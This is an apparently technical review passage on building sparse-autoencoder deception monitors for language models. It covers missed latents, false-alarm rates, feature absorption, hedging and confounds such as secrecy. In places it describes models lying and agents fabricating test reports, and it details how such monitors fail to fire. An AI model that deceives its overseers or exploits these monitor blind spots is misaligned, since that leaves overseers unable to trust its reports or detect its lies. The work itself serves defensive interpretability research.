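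The threshold can make a monitor miss latents that cover only a small share of cases. Suppose that no latent ever fires on a harmless case, so precision is 1. With recall r, F1 is then 2r/(1 + r). If the latents found so far catch 95% of deceptive cases and one more would catch the remaining 5%, adding it raises F1 from 0.974 to 1. This gain of 0.026 is below the threshold, so the test does not count the new latent. A subtype like the lies by omission in the earlier example could therefore have a perfect latent of its own that this procedure leaves out.

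Latents that each catch only a few cases can together catch many. If 20 latents each catch a separate 5% of cases, each one added after the seventeenth raises F1 by less than 0.03. A builder who stops at seventeen gets an F1 of 0.92, which looks good, but misses 15% of cases.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the measurement is precise enough. Chanin's 2026 audit repeated SAEBench's k-sparse probing test on the same SAE with different random seeds. The smallest reliable difference in accuracy between two single runs was 0.035 at k = 1 and 0.012 at k = 5. These figures are for accuracy averaged over five datasets, so they don't translate directly into F1 on one concept. But they suggest that a jump of 0.03 between one latent and two could be noise. A version of the test with 113 datasets and more careful tuning of the penalty cut the smallest reliable difference at k = 1 to 0.004. For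 a single concept, the builder can at least repeat the procedure with several seeds and different samples of the labelled data.

### Rare members and few examples

Some latents are never tested for F1 because no case in the labelled data activates them. If a latent fires on a share s of deceptive cases, a sample of n independent deceptive cases will miss all of those that activate it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For a latent that fires on 1% of cases and a sample of 100, this is 37%. A 95% chance of including at least one such case requires about 300 deceptive examples, and the same chance of including at least five requires about 900.

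One or two firings aren't enough to identify a rare latent, because a dictionary contains so many others. Suppose we have 100 deceptive and 100 honest replies, and a deception latent that fires on 2% of deceptive replies. It will typically fire on two of the deceptive replies and none of the honest ones. Suppose the dictionary also has 5,000 latents unrelated to deception, each of which fires on a random 0.5% of replies. By chance, about 270 of them will fire on two or more deceptive replies and no honest ones, so we can't pick out the real deception latent from the labelled data alone.

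The builder can look for latents related to those already found, since split latents often have similar decoder directions. Kim and colleagues' tool by default shortlists latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. This search needs no labels, but it can also miss some latents. Bricken and colleagues found a family of latents for words beginning with "P", each for a different context, by manual inspection rather than cosine similarity. Writing deceptive cases of kinds missing from the data is probably more useful, although it can only reveal latents for subtypes that someone has thought of.

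### What it costs to watch a whole family

The simplest way to use a family is to give each latent its own threshold and raise the alarm if any latent exceeds its threshold. This improves recall, but each added latent can also raise false alarms. If 20 latents each have a false alarm rate of 0.05% and their false alarms are independent, the joint rate is 1 − 0.9995²⁰ ≈ 0.995%. In the earlier example of a million conversations, of which 100 were deceptive, that means nearly 10,000 false alarms.

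The joint rate depends on whether the false alarms fall on the same conversations. In each row below, all 20 latents have a rate of 0.05%:

| Where the false alarms fall | Joint rate |
|---|---|
| Never on the same conversation | 1.00% |
| Independently | 0.995% |
| All within 1% of harmless conversations, where each latent fires 5% of the time | 0.64% |
| All within 0.1% of harmless conversations, where each latent fires half the time | 0.10% |
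| Always on the same conversations | 0.05% |

The middle rows could describe latents that all tend to fire on crime fiction. Independent false alarms are almost the worst case, and correlation can reduce the combined false alarm rate by up to a factor of 20. But the latents most worth adding are those that fire on cases the others miss, and their false alarms may well fall on different conversations too. In the simple model of splitting, the children never fire on the same input, so their false alarm rates add up. Over a whole conversation, however, different children can fire on different tokens, which brings the combined rate somewhat below the sum.

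Rare latents in the set add the most false alarms for each true one. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, a latent that covers 1% of deception would add at most one true alarm in the million conversations and up to 500 false ones. A review team might accept that for an especially dangerous kind of lie. A tripwire that halts the model would need a much higher threshold for that latent, which might then miss the one true case.

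Keeping the joint false-alarm rate of 20 latents at 0.1%, even if their false alarms never coincide, limits each latent to a rate of 0.005%. Confirming that rate for a single latent would take about 60,000 harmless cases, by the formula that gave 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. Fixing all the thresholds and then testing the combined alarm takes only 2,995 fresh harmless cases, and the test accounts for any correlation between the latents.

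## Testing whether a latent stays silent when it should fire

Even a carefully assembled family of latents can miss cases. A latent may fire on every kind of lie in its examples but fail to fire on one particular kind for no apparent reason. The best-understood cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named and traced to the sparsity penalty, the part of the training objective meant to make latents readable.

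### Why training favours gaps

Suppose a model represents a general feature, such as "deceptive", with direction g and a specific one, such as "phishing email", with direction s. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the activation is g when only the general feature is present and g + s when both are.

If each feature has its own latent, both latents fire at 1 on g + s, and the L1 penalty (the sum of the latent activations) is 2. The dictionary could instead replace the specific latent with a merged one whose decoder direction is (g + s)/√2, which also has length 1. The merged latent reconstructs g + s by firing at √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. The general latent has to stay silent on these inputs, because firing would add a second g to the reconstruction. Both dictionaries reconstruct every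 model activation exactly, so the L1 penalty favours the one whose general latent is silent on g + s.

No exact reconstruction can do better. If the decoder's constant offset is zero, the triangle inequality gives

Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ ≥ ‖Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖ = ‖x‖

so the penalty is never less than the length of the activation, which is 1 for g and √2 for g + s. The merged dictionary reaches this minimum on both.

The general latent can fire on g and stay silent on g + s if its encoder weights are g − s, because the dot product of those weights with g is 1 and with g + s is 0. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. For a ReLU latent, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the paper's terms, absorption tilts the boundary until the specific cases fall on the side where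 the latent doesn't fire.

Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can reach this state gradually, with the loss falling all the way. They use a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder vector | Activation on g | Activation on g + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | g − δs | g | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Specific | s | s + δg | 0 | 1 |

On g + s, the copy is (1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s, so it is exact for every δ. If both features are present with probability p₁₁ and the general one alone with probability p₁₀, the average penalty is

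p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls as δ rises, provided the two features ever occur together.

This version of the penalty counts only activations, so part of its drop from 2 to 1 on g + s comes from ignoring the specific latent's decoder vector, which grows from length 1 to √2. If the penalty also counts decoder length, as in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, it becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²) on g + s. This still falls at every step, from 2 to 1.41, because its slope, −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²), is always negative, so the conclusion holds. But the proof assumes a perfect hierarchy and features at right angles, and it shows only that the penalty falls along this path, not that training follows it.

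### What training does in a toy model

To test whether training produces absorption, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. One general feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the other three on 5%. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly.

The team then changed one of the 5% features so that it occurred only together with the general one, still on 5% of inputs. The general latent now fired only when the general feature was present without the specific one, so it was silent on a fifth of the inputs that contained its feature. The specific latent's decoder direction had become a mixture of both features. The two latents for the unrelated features were unaffected.

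A builder could easily miss this gap. The general latent's precision is still perfect, so reviewing the cases where it fires would not reveal the ones it missed. Its decoder direction also matches the general feature exactly, and the reconstruction is as good as before.

When the strength of the general feature varied a little, the general latent sometimes fired weakly instead of staying silent:

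| Strength of general feature | Strength of specific feature | Activation of general latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The merged latent adds the two features in a fixed proportion, so the general latent fires weakly to supply whatever is missing. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 misses an activation of 0.22 just as it misses an activation of zero.

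Absorption was weaker when the hierarchy was imperfect. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 if both features were present, compared with 1.00 if only the general feature was.

TopK designs have no L1 penalty, but absorption also appeared in a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of latents per input. Using one latent instead of two for a pair of features leaves room for another latent, which improves the reconstruction. TopK designs can also silence a latent without absorption. In what Zhang and colleagues call rank interference, a latent has a positive score but is dropped because enough others score higher. A builder can tell the two apart by checking the latent's score before the TopK selection, which is still positive under rank interference but zero or close to it under full absorption in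 the toy model.

### The latent that missed "short"

The clearest example in a real language model comes from Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues examined a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", although a linear probe correctly classifies "short" as starting with S and the model can spell it.

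Latent 1085 fires there instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", and those examples don't suggest any connection to first letters. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 typically does, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

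A similar contribution doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the team ran two ablation tests, which set a latent's activation to zero and measure how the model's output changes. The prompt gave examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of "short". The team measured the model's score for the right letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. They added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that this error wouldn't affect the answer.

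Ablating latent 1085 changed the outcome by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. Latent 1085 also carries other information about the word, so the effect might not have come from the "starts with S" direction. The team removed that direction from the latent's decoder vector and ablated what was left. The large effect disappeared, so the model's answer depended on the latent's small component along the "starts with S" direction.

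These tests show that the model still had the information and used it, even though the latent that seemed to represent it was silent. In a related experiment, the team tried to change the model's answers by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. The answers changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others, which suggests that "short" isn't the only case.

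### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues turned the example into a procedure. For each letter:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter on the model's activations, and keep a fifth of the tokens for testing.
2. Find the main latents for the letter with a k-sparse probe, adding a latent whenever it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
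4. Estimate the ablation effect of every active latent on each of these tokens.
5. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

The team chose the thresholds by manual inspection and reports that the results hardly change for any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, or any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and some of their own for small Qwen and Llama models. The rate varied widely between letters and also depended on the dictionary's width and L0.

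The absorption rate can be lower than the monitor's miss rate. Suppose that the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens starting with S, the main latents are silent on 120 of them, and 70 of those pass the test in step 5. The absorption rate is 7%, but the latents miss 12% of the tokens that the probe catches. On the other 50, several latents might jointly encode the letter, or the SAE might fail to encode it. Neither rate counts tokens that the probe gets wrong.

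Chanin and colleagues consider the rate an underestimate. Their test excludes cases where the main latents still fire weakly, so it misses all partial absorption. It also requires one dominant absorbing latent, so it misses cases where two or three act together. The test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will write the answer, and ablating a latent at the word has almost no effect. Later layers may have just as much absorption, but this test can't detect it.

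### The SAEBench version

*SAEBench* replaces the ablation with a geometric test that works at every layer. If p is the unit vector in the probe's direction, latent i contributes fᵢ(dᵢ · p) along it. The test compares these contributions with x · p, the whole activation's component along p.

The absorption metric applies to tokens that the probe classifies correctly and on which the main latents contribute less than x · p. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives the remaining thresholds: up to three other latents can count as absorbing, each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must contribute at least 40% of x · p. A token's score is the absorbing latents' contribution divided by the combined contribution of the absorbing and main latents.

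Suppose that x · p is 10, the main latents contribute 3, and two other latents that are similar enough to the probe contribute 4 and 2. These two absorbing latents supply 60% of x · p, which is above the 40% threshold. The score is therefore 6/(6 + 3) = 67%. The original procedure would count no absorption here, because a main latent is still firing.

SAEBench's mean score averages these shares. A separate score for full absorption counts only tokens on which the main latents are silent and a single other latent contributes at least 40% of x · p, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025. On a published SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi measured a mean absorption of 66.1% on first letters but a full absorption of 17.0%, which suggests that most of its absorption is partial.

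Mean absorption can also be lower than full absorption. In one group of TopK SAEs for GPT-2 Small, mean absorption was 11.6% and full absorption was 22.0%, probably because the mean score uses a stricter cosine threshold. Chanin and colleagues found that absorbing latents typically have a similarity between 0.05 and 0.15, so a minimum of 0.1 excludes many of them. Latent 1085, at 0.12, is just above that minimum.

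The geometric test is faster than ablation and detects partial absorption, but it doesn't show that the model uses the contribution it measures. Chanin and colleagues prefer to count only full silence when testing a latent as a classifier. That makes sense if the latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero. A monitor usually has a higher threshold, so its builder should count every true case that falls below that threshold, however the benchmark would classify it.

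The noise in these scores is also less well understood than the noise in some other SAEBench metrics. Chanin's 2026 audit of the benchmark left out the absorption metric, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

### Evidence beyond spelling

Testing on first letters is convenient because every label is exact, and it is still standard. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes a hierarchical dictionary and measures its absorption on this task. But spelling is an unusual concept, and anyone building a monitor needs to know whether absorption also affects concepts that depend on meaning.

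Dalili and Mahdavi tested ten families of concepts in GPT-2 Small: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family had between 4 and 16 members, such as the days from Monday to Sunday. The examples were natural occurrences in web text and other documents, rather than spelling prompts. For each family, the researchers trained a probe to detect any member, found the main latents, and applied the SAEBench thresholds. These are the averages over three seeds for dictionaries with 24,576 latents and an L0 of about 120:

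| SAE design | First letters, mean | First letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 25.2% |

Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing width. Mean absorption was higher for the families than for first letters in all three designs. In at least a quarter of the cases that the probe identified, the main latents were silent and another latent carried a large part of the family's direction. So absorption, at least as this benchmark measures it, is not limited to spelling.

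Some of what the benchmark counts as absorption may be splitting. In a family of 16 countries, a latent for one country could easily raise F1 too little to count as a main latent, and the benchmark would count its cases as absorbed. The researchers also found 77 latents in a Mistral-7B dictionary that respond to the names of months. The 12 dominant latents supplied only 28% of the group's total activation on month names. That looks more like a concept spread over many latents than one general latent with a few gaps.

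Splitting and absorption cause a monitor to miss in the same way, but the remedies may differ. For splitting, the builder can add the missing latents to the family. An absorbing latent may be a poor addition because it can have its own meaning. Latent 1085 would work well in a monitor for words starting with S, since every "short" starts with S. But if the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one, the added latent would raise false alarms.

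TopK's mean family absorption also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over the three seeds, compared with 1.4 points for BatchTopK. The comparison used GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, and *SAEBench* found that scores based on labelled concepts followed different patterns in a small model than in Gemma 2 2B, perhaps because small models represent the concepts less robustly. Dalili and Mahdavi also ran the comparison to support their own design, which fires latents in groups and scored lower on both family measures.

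Synthetic data can remove the need for a probe. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and arranges 10,880 of them in 128 hierarchies, each with a root feature and three levels below it. It matches each latent to the most similar true feature and measures the latent's precision and recall directly, so it can count every miss. This works well for comparing training methods, but it can't show which real concepts have latents that stay silent when they should fire.

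### Searching for absorption without labels

All the tests on real models start from a concept that someone chose and labelled. An automatic search would be especially useful for deception, because it might reveal gaps that nobody had thought to test.

One approach is to look for pairs of latents that affect the model in similar ways but never fire on the same token. The "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent are one such pair, since both give the model the information that a word starts with S. Researchers can find such pairs by ablating each latent in one SAE and recording which latents change in a second SAE at a later layer.

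This search didn't work reliably when tried on Gemma 2 2B. Some of the pairs it found seemed unrelated. Others did fire together once someone wrote a suitable prompt, even though the search had used about a million prompts. It also flagged pairs of latents that each respond to a single word. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and never fire on the same token, but neither has absorbed anything from the other. The search can also flag ordinary splits, such as latents for a capital L and a lower-case l, because they never fire on the same token either. In theory, the search also fails if the second SAE has the same absorption as the first, because each ablation then changes a different latent.

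Absorption may also be detectable from the weights. In the toy model, it changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder, and the specific latent's decoder but not its encoder. Under full absorption, the two encoders therefore have a cosine similarity of −0.71 and the two decoders +0.71. A program could scan a dictionary for pairs with this pattern without running the language model. Chanin and colleagues suggest using the asymmetry between encoder and decoder to detect absorption, but warn that it can have other causes. The signal would probably be much weaker in a real dictionary. Latent 1085's similarity with the probe was only 0.12, and latents can overlap that much for many other reasons.

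### From spelling to deception

No published study appears to have measured absorption for deception or harm. The closest evidence is DeLeeuw and colleagues' finding that latents with deception labels did not fire during most of a model's lies. Absorption could explain this, as could misleading labels, but the researchers didn't test whether other latents carried a deception direction during those lies.

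There is good reason to expect some absorption, because on any subject it requires only a general feature, a specific feature that rarely occurs without it, and an objective that rewards sparsity. Phishing emails and Ponzi schemes are always deceptive and probably common enough in web text to have their own latents, so a general deception latent could stay silent on them.

Absorption may affect deceptive acts by a model less. Test reports are usually honest, so a latent for test reports is unlikely to include the deception direction. Even a 5% exception rate weakened absorption considerably in the toy model. But absorption depends on how often the features occur together in the SAE's training text, not in the monitored traffic. If test reports in that text were nearly always fabricated, the general deception latent could learn not to fire on them. The monitor could then miss fabricated reports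 from an agent that was honest at deployment and later began to cheat.

The model may also represent deception as many features rather than one. If so, the latents' failure to fire would be due to splitting or a badly chosen target. We therefore can't use the percentages for letters and weekdays to estimate how often latents miss deception, but they show that a builder has to test for gaps.

The ablation test is hard to transfer because it needs a prompt that reliably produces the behaviour and a one-token answer that depends on the feature. "What is the first letter?" has such an answer, but most lies don't. The geometric test needs only labelled cases, so a builder could adapt it to a deception monitor:

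1. Train a probe on labelled lies and honest replies. Set its threshold and those of the latents to the same false alarm rate.
2. In fresh data, collect the lies that the probe catches and the monitored latents miss.
3. On the tokens where the probe's score is highest, list the other latents that contribute most to the probe's direction.
4. Look for latents that appear again and again in this list, and read their examples to form a guess about what the missed lies have in common.
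5. Write new pairs of lies that differ only in that respect, and check whether the monitor catches one of each pair and misses the other.

The last step needs few cases. If a latent caught 80% of phishing emails, the chance of it missing ten independent ones in a row would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Ten well-chosen examples can therefore expose a kind of phishing email that the latent always misses, even if thousands of random conversations might not include one. The difficulty is knowing which ten to write, and the latents from step 4 can help identify them.

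The procedure can't find cases that both the latent and the probe miss. A first-letter probe is close to perfect, so it misses few tokens, but deception probes have large gaps, such as the 2% recall on unprompted lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues found. If the probe has learned something other than deception, the latents that seem to absorb its direction may have nothing to do with lying. Comparing the monitor directly with the labels avoids both problems and is enough to show whether the monitor misses a labelled kind of lie. The probe then helps to explain the miss and to find a latent that covers it.

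A builder also has to repeat these tests when the model changes. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) study what happens to an existing SAE when a company prunes the model, deleting some of its weights to make it cheaper to run. Pruning shifts the activations, so a latent can stop firing on cases it used to catch. Standard reconstruction scores may not reveal this, because they average over all latents and tokens. According to Gupte and colleagues, a score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving incorrectly, and the deception latent could be one of them.

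## Separating the concept from others that occur with it

A latent can also appear to detect deception when it actually responds to something that often occurs with it, such as fiction, persuasion, secrecy or harm. This can happen if the two always appear together in the test data.

Suppose a latent responds only to secrecy, and 90% of the deceptive replies in a test set involve a secret, compared with 10% of the honest ones. As a detector of deception, the latent has a recall of 90%, a false alarm rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.90. If every reply involved a secret, its AUROC would be 0.5.

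### Latents that follow the companion

Secrecy and deception are easy to confuse. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what part of a layer computes. They gave a small Qwen model a random string, told it to keep the string hidden, and then asked for it. Any reply that didn't reveal the string counted as deceptive, so even an open refusal would count. The two most central units in their analysis had labels about secrecy and obscuring information. Steering against both made the model reveal the string in every case where it had previously withheld it, compared with 46% for control pairs. The units affect whether the model keeps a secret, but the experiment doesn't show whether they respond to a lie about something that isn't secret.

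Even a stock phrase can occur with a concept often enough to be confused with it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked latents that fired more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and inserted them into text without reasoning. This noticeably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

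For 248 of the latents that passed, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text with the suspected wording but no reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. None of these latents tracked reasoning reliably. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The search could stop after three counterexamples of each kind, so it shows that these failures exist, but not how often they would occur in real traffic.

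Ma and colleagues offer a reason why sparsity may favour such cues. Suppose a cue always adds 1 along one direction, while the behaviour varies so much that its contribution, also of length 1, is spread over 100 directions at 0.1 each. If the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles, minimising the standard SAE loss lowers each coefficient by λ/2, where λ is the weight on sparsity, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the cue's latent fires at 0.8 and the other 100 do not fire. Lies vary widely in wording and subject, so sparsity could plausibly favour cues over deception in the same way.

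### Building pairs that hold the companion fixed

To separate deception from a companion, a builder needs cases with both, cases with neither, and cases with each one alone. Ordinary data tend to lack the last kind:

| Companion | Present without deception | Deception without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | A character lies in a story the user asked for | An agent invents a test result |
| Persuasion | An honest argument for a vaccine | A false meeting time, stated flatly |
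| Secrecy | "I can't share the password" | A false answer about a public fact |
| Harm | An accurate description of a poison | A false claim to have read a harmless file |

The builder can then write pairs of replies that differ only in whether they deceive. After the same instruction and question, "I can't share the password" and "There is no password" both keep the secret, but only the second deceives. A deception latent's activation should differ between these two replies, but not between an honest refusal to share a password and an honest answer about the weather. Fictional scenarios need extra care. Smith and colleagues argue that a model in one may only be playing a deceptive character, without intending to mislead anyone.

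The two basic ways to vary deception are to change the situation and to change the answer, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses both. In one of its test sets, the question and answer are identical in each pair, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes the answer deceptive. This rules out the answer's wording as a cue, but a detector could still follow the prompt. In another set, the scenario and question are the same and the answers differ, so a detector could follow the wording instead. A latent that passes both kinds of test is a much more convincing indicator of deception than one that passes only one.

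Bajwa and Poesio also included difficult negatives for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief. In 29% of their negative training examples, the model agreed with a user who was right, so a detector of mere agreement would misclassify these. For deception, honest refusals and requested fiction could serve as difficult negatives.

The contrasting instructions used to train a probe can affect its performance more than the technical settings. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes 2,000 deception probes trained with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, layers, datasets and token choices. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the layer explained 2.7%.

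A detector can pass one control and fail another, as von Klinski and colleagues found with linear probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In their main dataset, true answers came from the default assistant and false ones from personas such as a conspiracy theorist, so the system prompt gave away the label. They then put both answers under the persona's prompt. A separate test set truth against obedience: the prompt demanded square brackets, but the correct answer to 7 + 6 came in round ones and a wrong answer in square ones. These are the AUROCs for truthfulness:

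| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the obedience test, the probe trained on replies to the same prompt nearly always ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful, although it had looked robust until then. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe, their own, on data that deliberately set truth against obedience, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its improvement on the personas is better evidence, though its lowest scores were on personas from fictional worlds, such as a British wizard.

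Studying deception in agents requires matched tasks as well as matched sentences. Each pressured task in *AgentDecept* (2026) has a clean version that removes the pressure, such as a quota, but keeps the objective. A difference between the two runs still doesn't prove deception, so someone has to check what the agent saw, did and told the user. SAE latents may help to separate deception from harm, since *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that they improved some deception probes in a harm-pressure setting.

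### Feature hedging

Good pairs can reveal that a latent responds to a concept that occurs with the intended one, but the dictionary itself may be the cause. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when a dictionary is too narrow to give two correlated features their own latents, one latent can mix both.

Suppose that concealment is present on 25% of inputs and that deception occurs only with concealment, on 5% of inputs. The two directions, c and d, have length 1 and are at right angles. The dictionary has a single latent, with no offset and with the same vector for its encoder and decoder. It could represent concealment perfectly by using c. But a vector of length 1 that mixes in some deception, 0.97c + 0.23d, gives a lower average error:

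| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error with c | Squared error with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment only | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Concealment and deception | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

Compared with a pure latent, the mixture adds a small error in the common case but greatly reduces the error in the rare one. Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent sparse autoencoder (SAE) with these probabilities and found almost the same mixture, with the latent about a quarter as similar to the rarer feature as to the common one. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one.

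This latent would fire at 0.97 on honest concealment and 1.20 on deceptive concealment. A monitor with a threshold of 1.1 would make no errors if concealment always had the same strength. If the strength varied by 25%, the monitor would flag strong honest concealment and miss weak deceptive concealment.

Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. When the two features were only correlated, the SAE mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but separated them under a strong one. When they tended not to occur together, the latent picked up a negative share of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. A deception latent with a negative share of "weather report" would fire less on a deceptive weather report, so hedging can cause misses as well as false alarms.

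Absorption can involve the same two features, but it arises differently:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction loss |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few for both |
| Relation between features | One nearly always implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the latent | Leaves gaps in its firing | Mixes in the companion |
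| Encoder and decoder | Change differently | Change in the same way |
| In a wider dictionary | Tends to get worse | Tends to get better |

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had included parts of the features that the new ones took over, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions. In Gemma-2-2B, this shift was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even with 65,536 latents it was above the level expected from noise. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages removed a component from an older latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

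A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can mix features together even when it has enough latents to represent each one separately. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from five correlated features, with two active on average. An SAE with five latents recovered all five features when it could use two latents at a time, but mixed them when it could use only 1.8 on average.

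### Details that switch latents off

Matched pairs often add a detail to a sentence. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested the natural expectation that this adds latents without removing any, so that "yellow shovel" activates roughly the latents for "shovel" plus those for "yellow".

In toy models, the latents active for two features together matched the expected set, the union of those active for each feature alone, fairly well. The team trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features in 50 dimensions and measured the match with three scores: the share of expected latents that fired, the share of firing latents that were expected, and the size of the two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. All three were mostly between 0.8 and 1. In 1,000 dimensions, with up to 5,000 features, the scores were poor in very narrow dictionaries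 but high in sufficiently wide ones, sometimes even with fewer latents than features.

For real language models, the team wrote 200 sequences by hand. Each started with a noun in the sentence "This is a [noun]." and added up to five compatible adjectives in front of it, such as a colour, a size or a condition. They recorded only the latents active on the noun's own tokens. If A₀ is the set for the bare noun and Aₖ the set after k adjectives, the lost-latent rate is

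Rₖ = (number of latents in A₀ but not in Aₖ) / (number of latents in A₀)

If "shovel" activates 60 latents and 36 of them still fire in "yellow shovel", the other 24 have stopped firing, so the rate is 24/60 = 40%. New latents that fire in "yellow shovel" don't change this rate.

Adding adjectives typically removed between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. A single adjective removed about half of them in deep layers and fewer in early ones. Going from one adjective to five raised the share lost by roughly 20 percentage points, with smaller increases after the second. In comparisons of each phrase with the one just before it, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. The pattern was broadly similar in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

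Some of the lost latents may have had little to do with shovels. Adding an adjective also changes the noun's position and the word before it, so a latent for "noun directly after *a*" would also be lost. The design doesn't separate such latents from those that represent the object.

To look for the cause, Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's SAE to earlier layers. They found that many lost latents had been active there, about 60% in the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model. Most had been active on the noun itself. So the model may already have used some of this information before the layer where the latent was silent.

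The SAE gives each latent a score, then sets low scores to zero. A strongly negative score before that step would suggest that the adjective pushed the activation away from the latent's direction. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had scores near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. In Mistral 7B, almost all were negative, so the mechanism seems to differ between models.

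Interference between overlapping directions could explain part of the loss. Adding random combinations of latent directions to a noun's activation caused latents to be lost at rates similar to the real ones in some early and middle Gemma layers. But these simulated losses didn't grow with depth as the real ones did, and they differed sharply between models whose real losses were similar.

Absorption is another possible explanation, but Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main one, because the Gemma SAEs have a Matryoshka design meant to reduce absorption and still lose latents much as the others do. This evidence is fairly weak, since the SAEs also belong to different language models, and Dalili and Mahdavi still measured substantial absorption in Matryoshka SAEs.

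### When the number of active latents is fixed

In a TopK SAE, some of this loss is unavoidable. If exactly 50 latents fire on every token and an adjective brings in 12 new ones, 12 old ones must drop out, a loss of 24%. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies the fixed number of latents per token as a key drawback of the design.

Through rank interference, added detail can stop a deception latent from firing without lowering its score. Suppose only the fifty highest-scoring latents fire, and the deception latent scores 3.0 on a short lie. If the fiftieth-highest score is 2.5, the latent fires. In a more detailed sentence, the fiftieth-highest score might be 3.5, and the latent would not fire even though it still scored 3.0.

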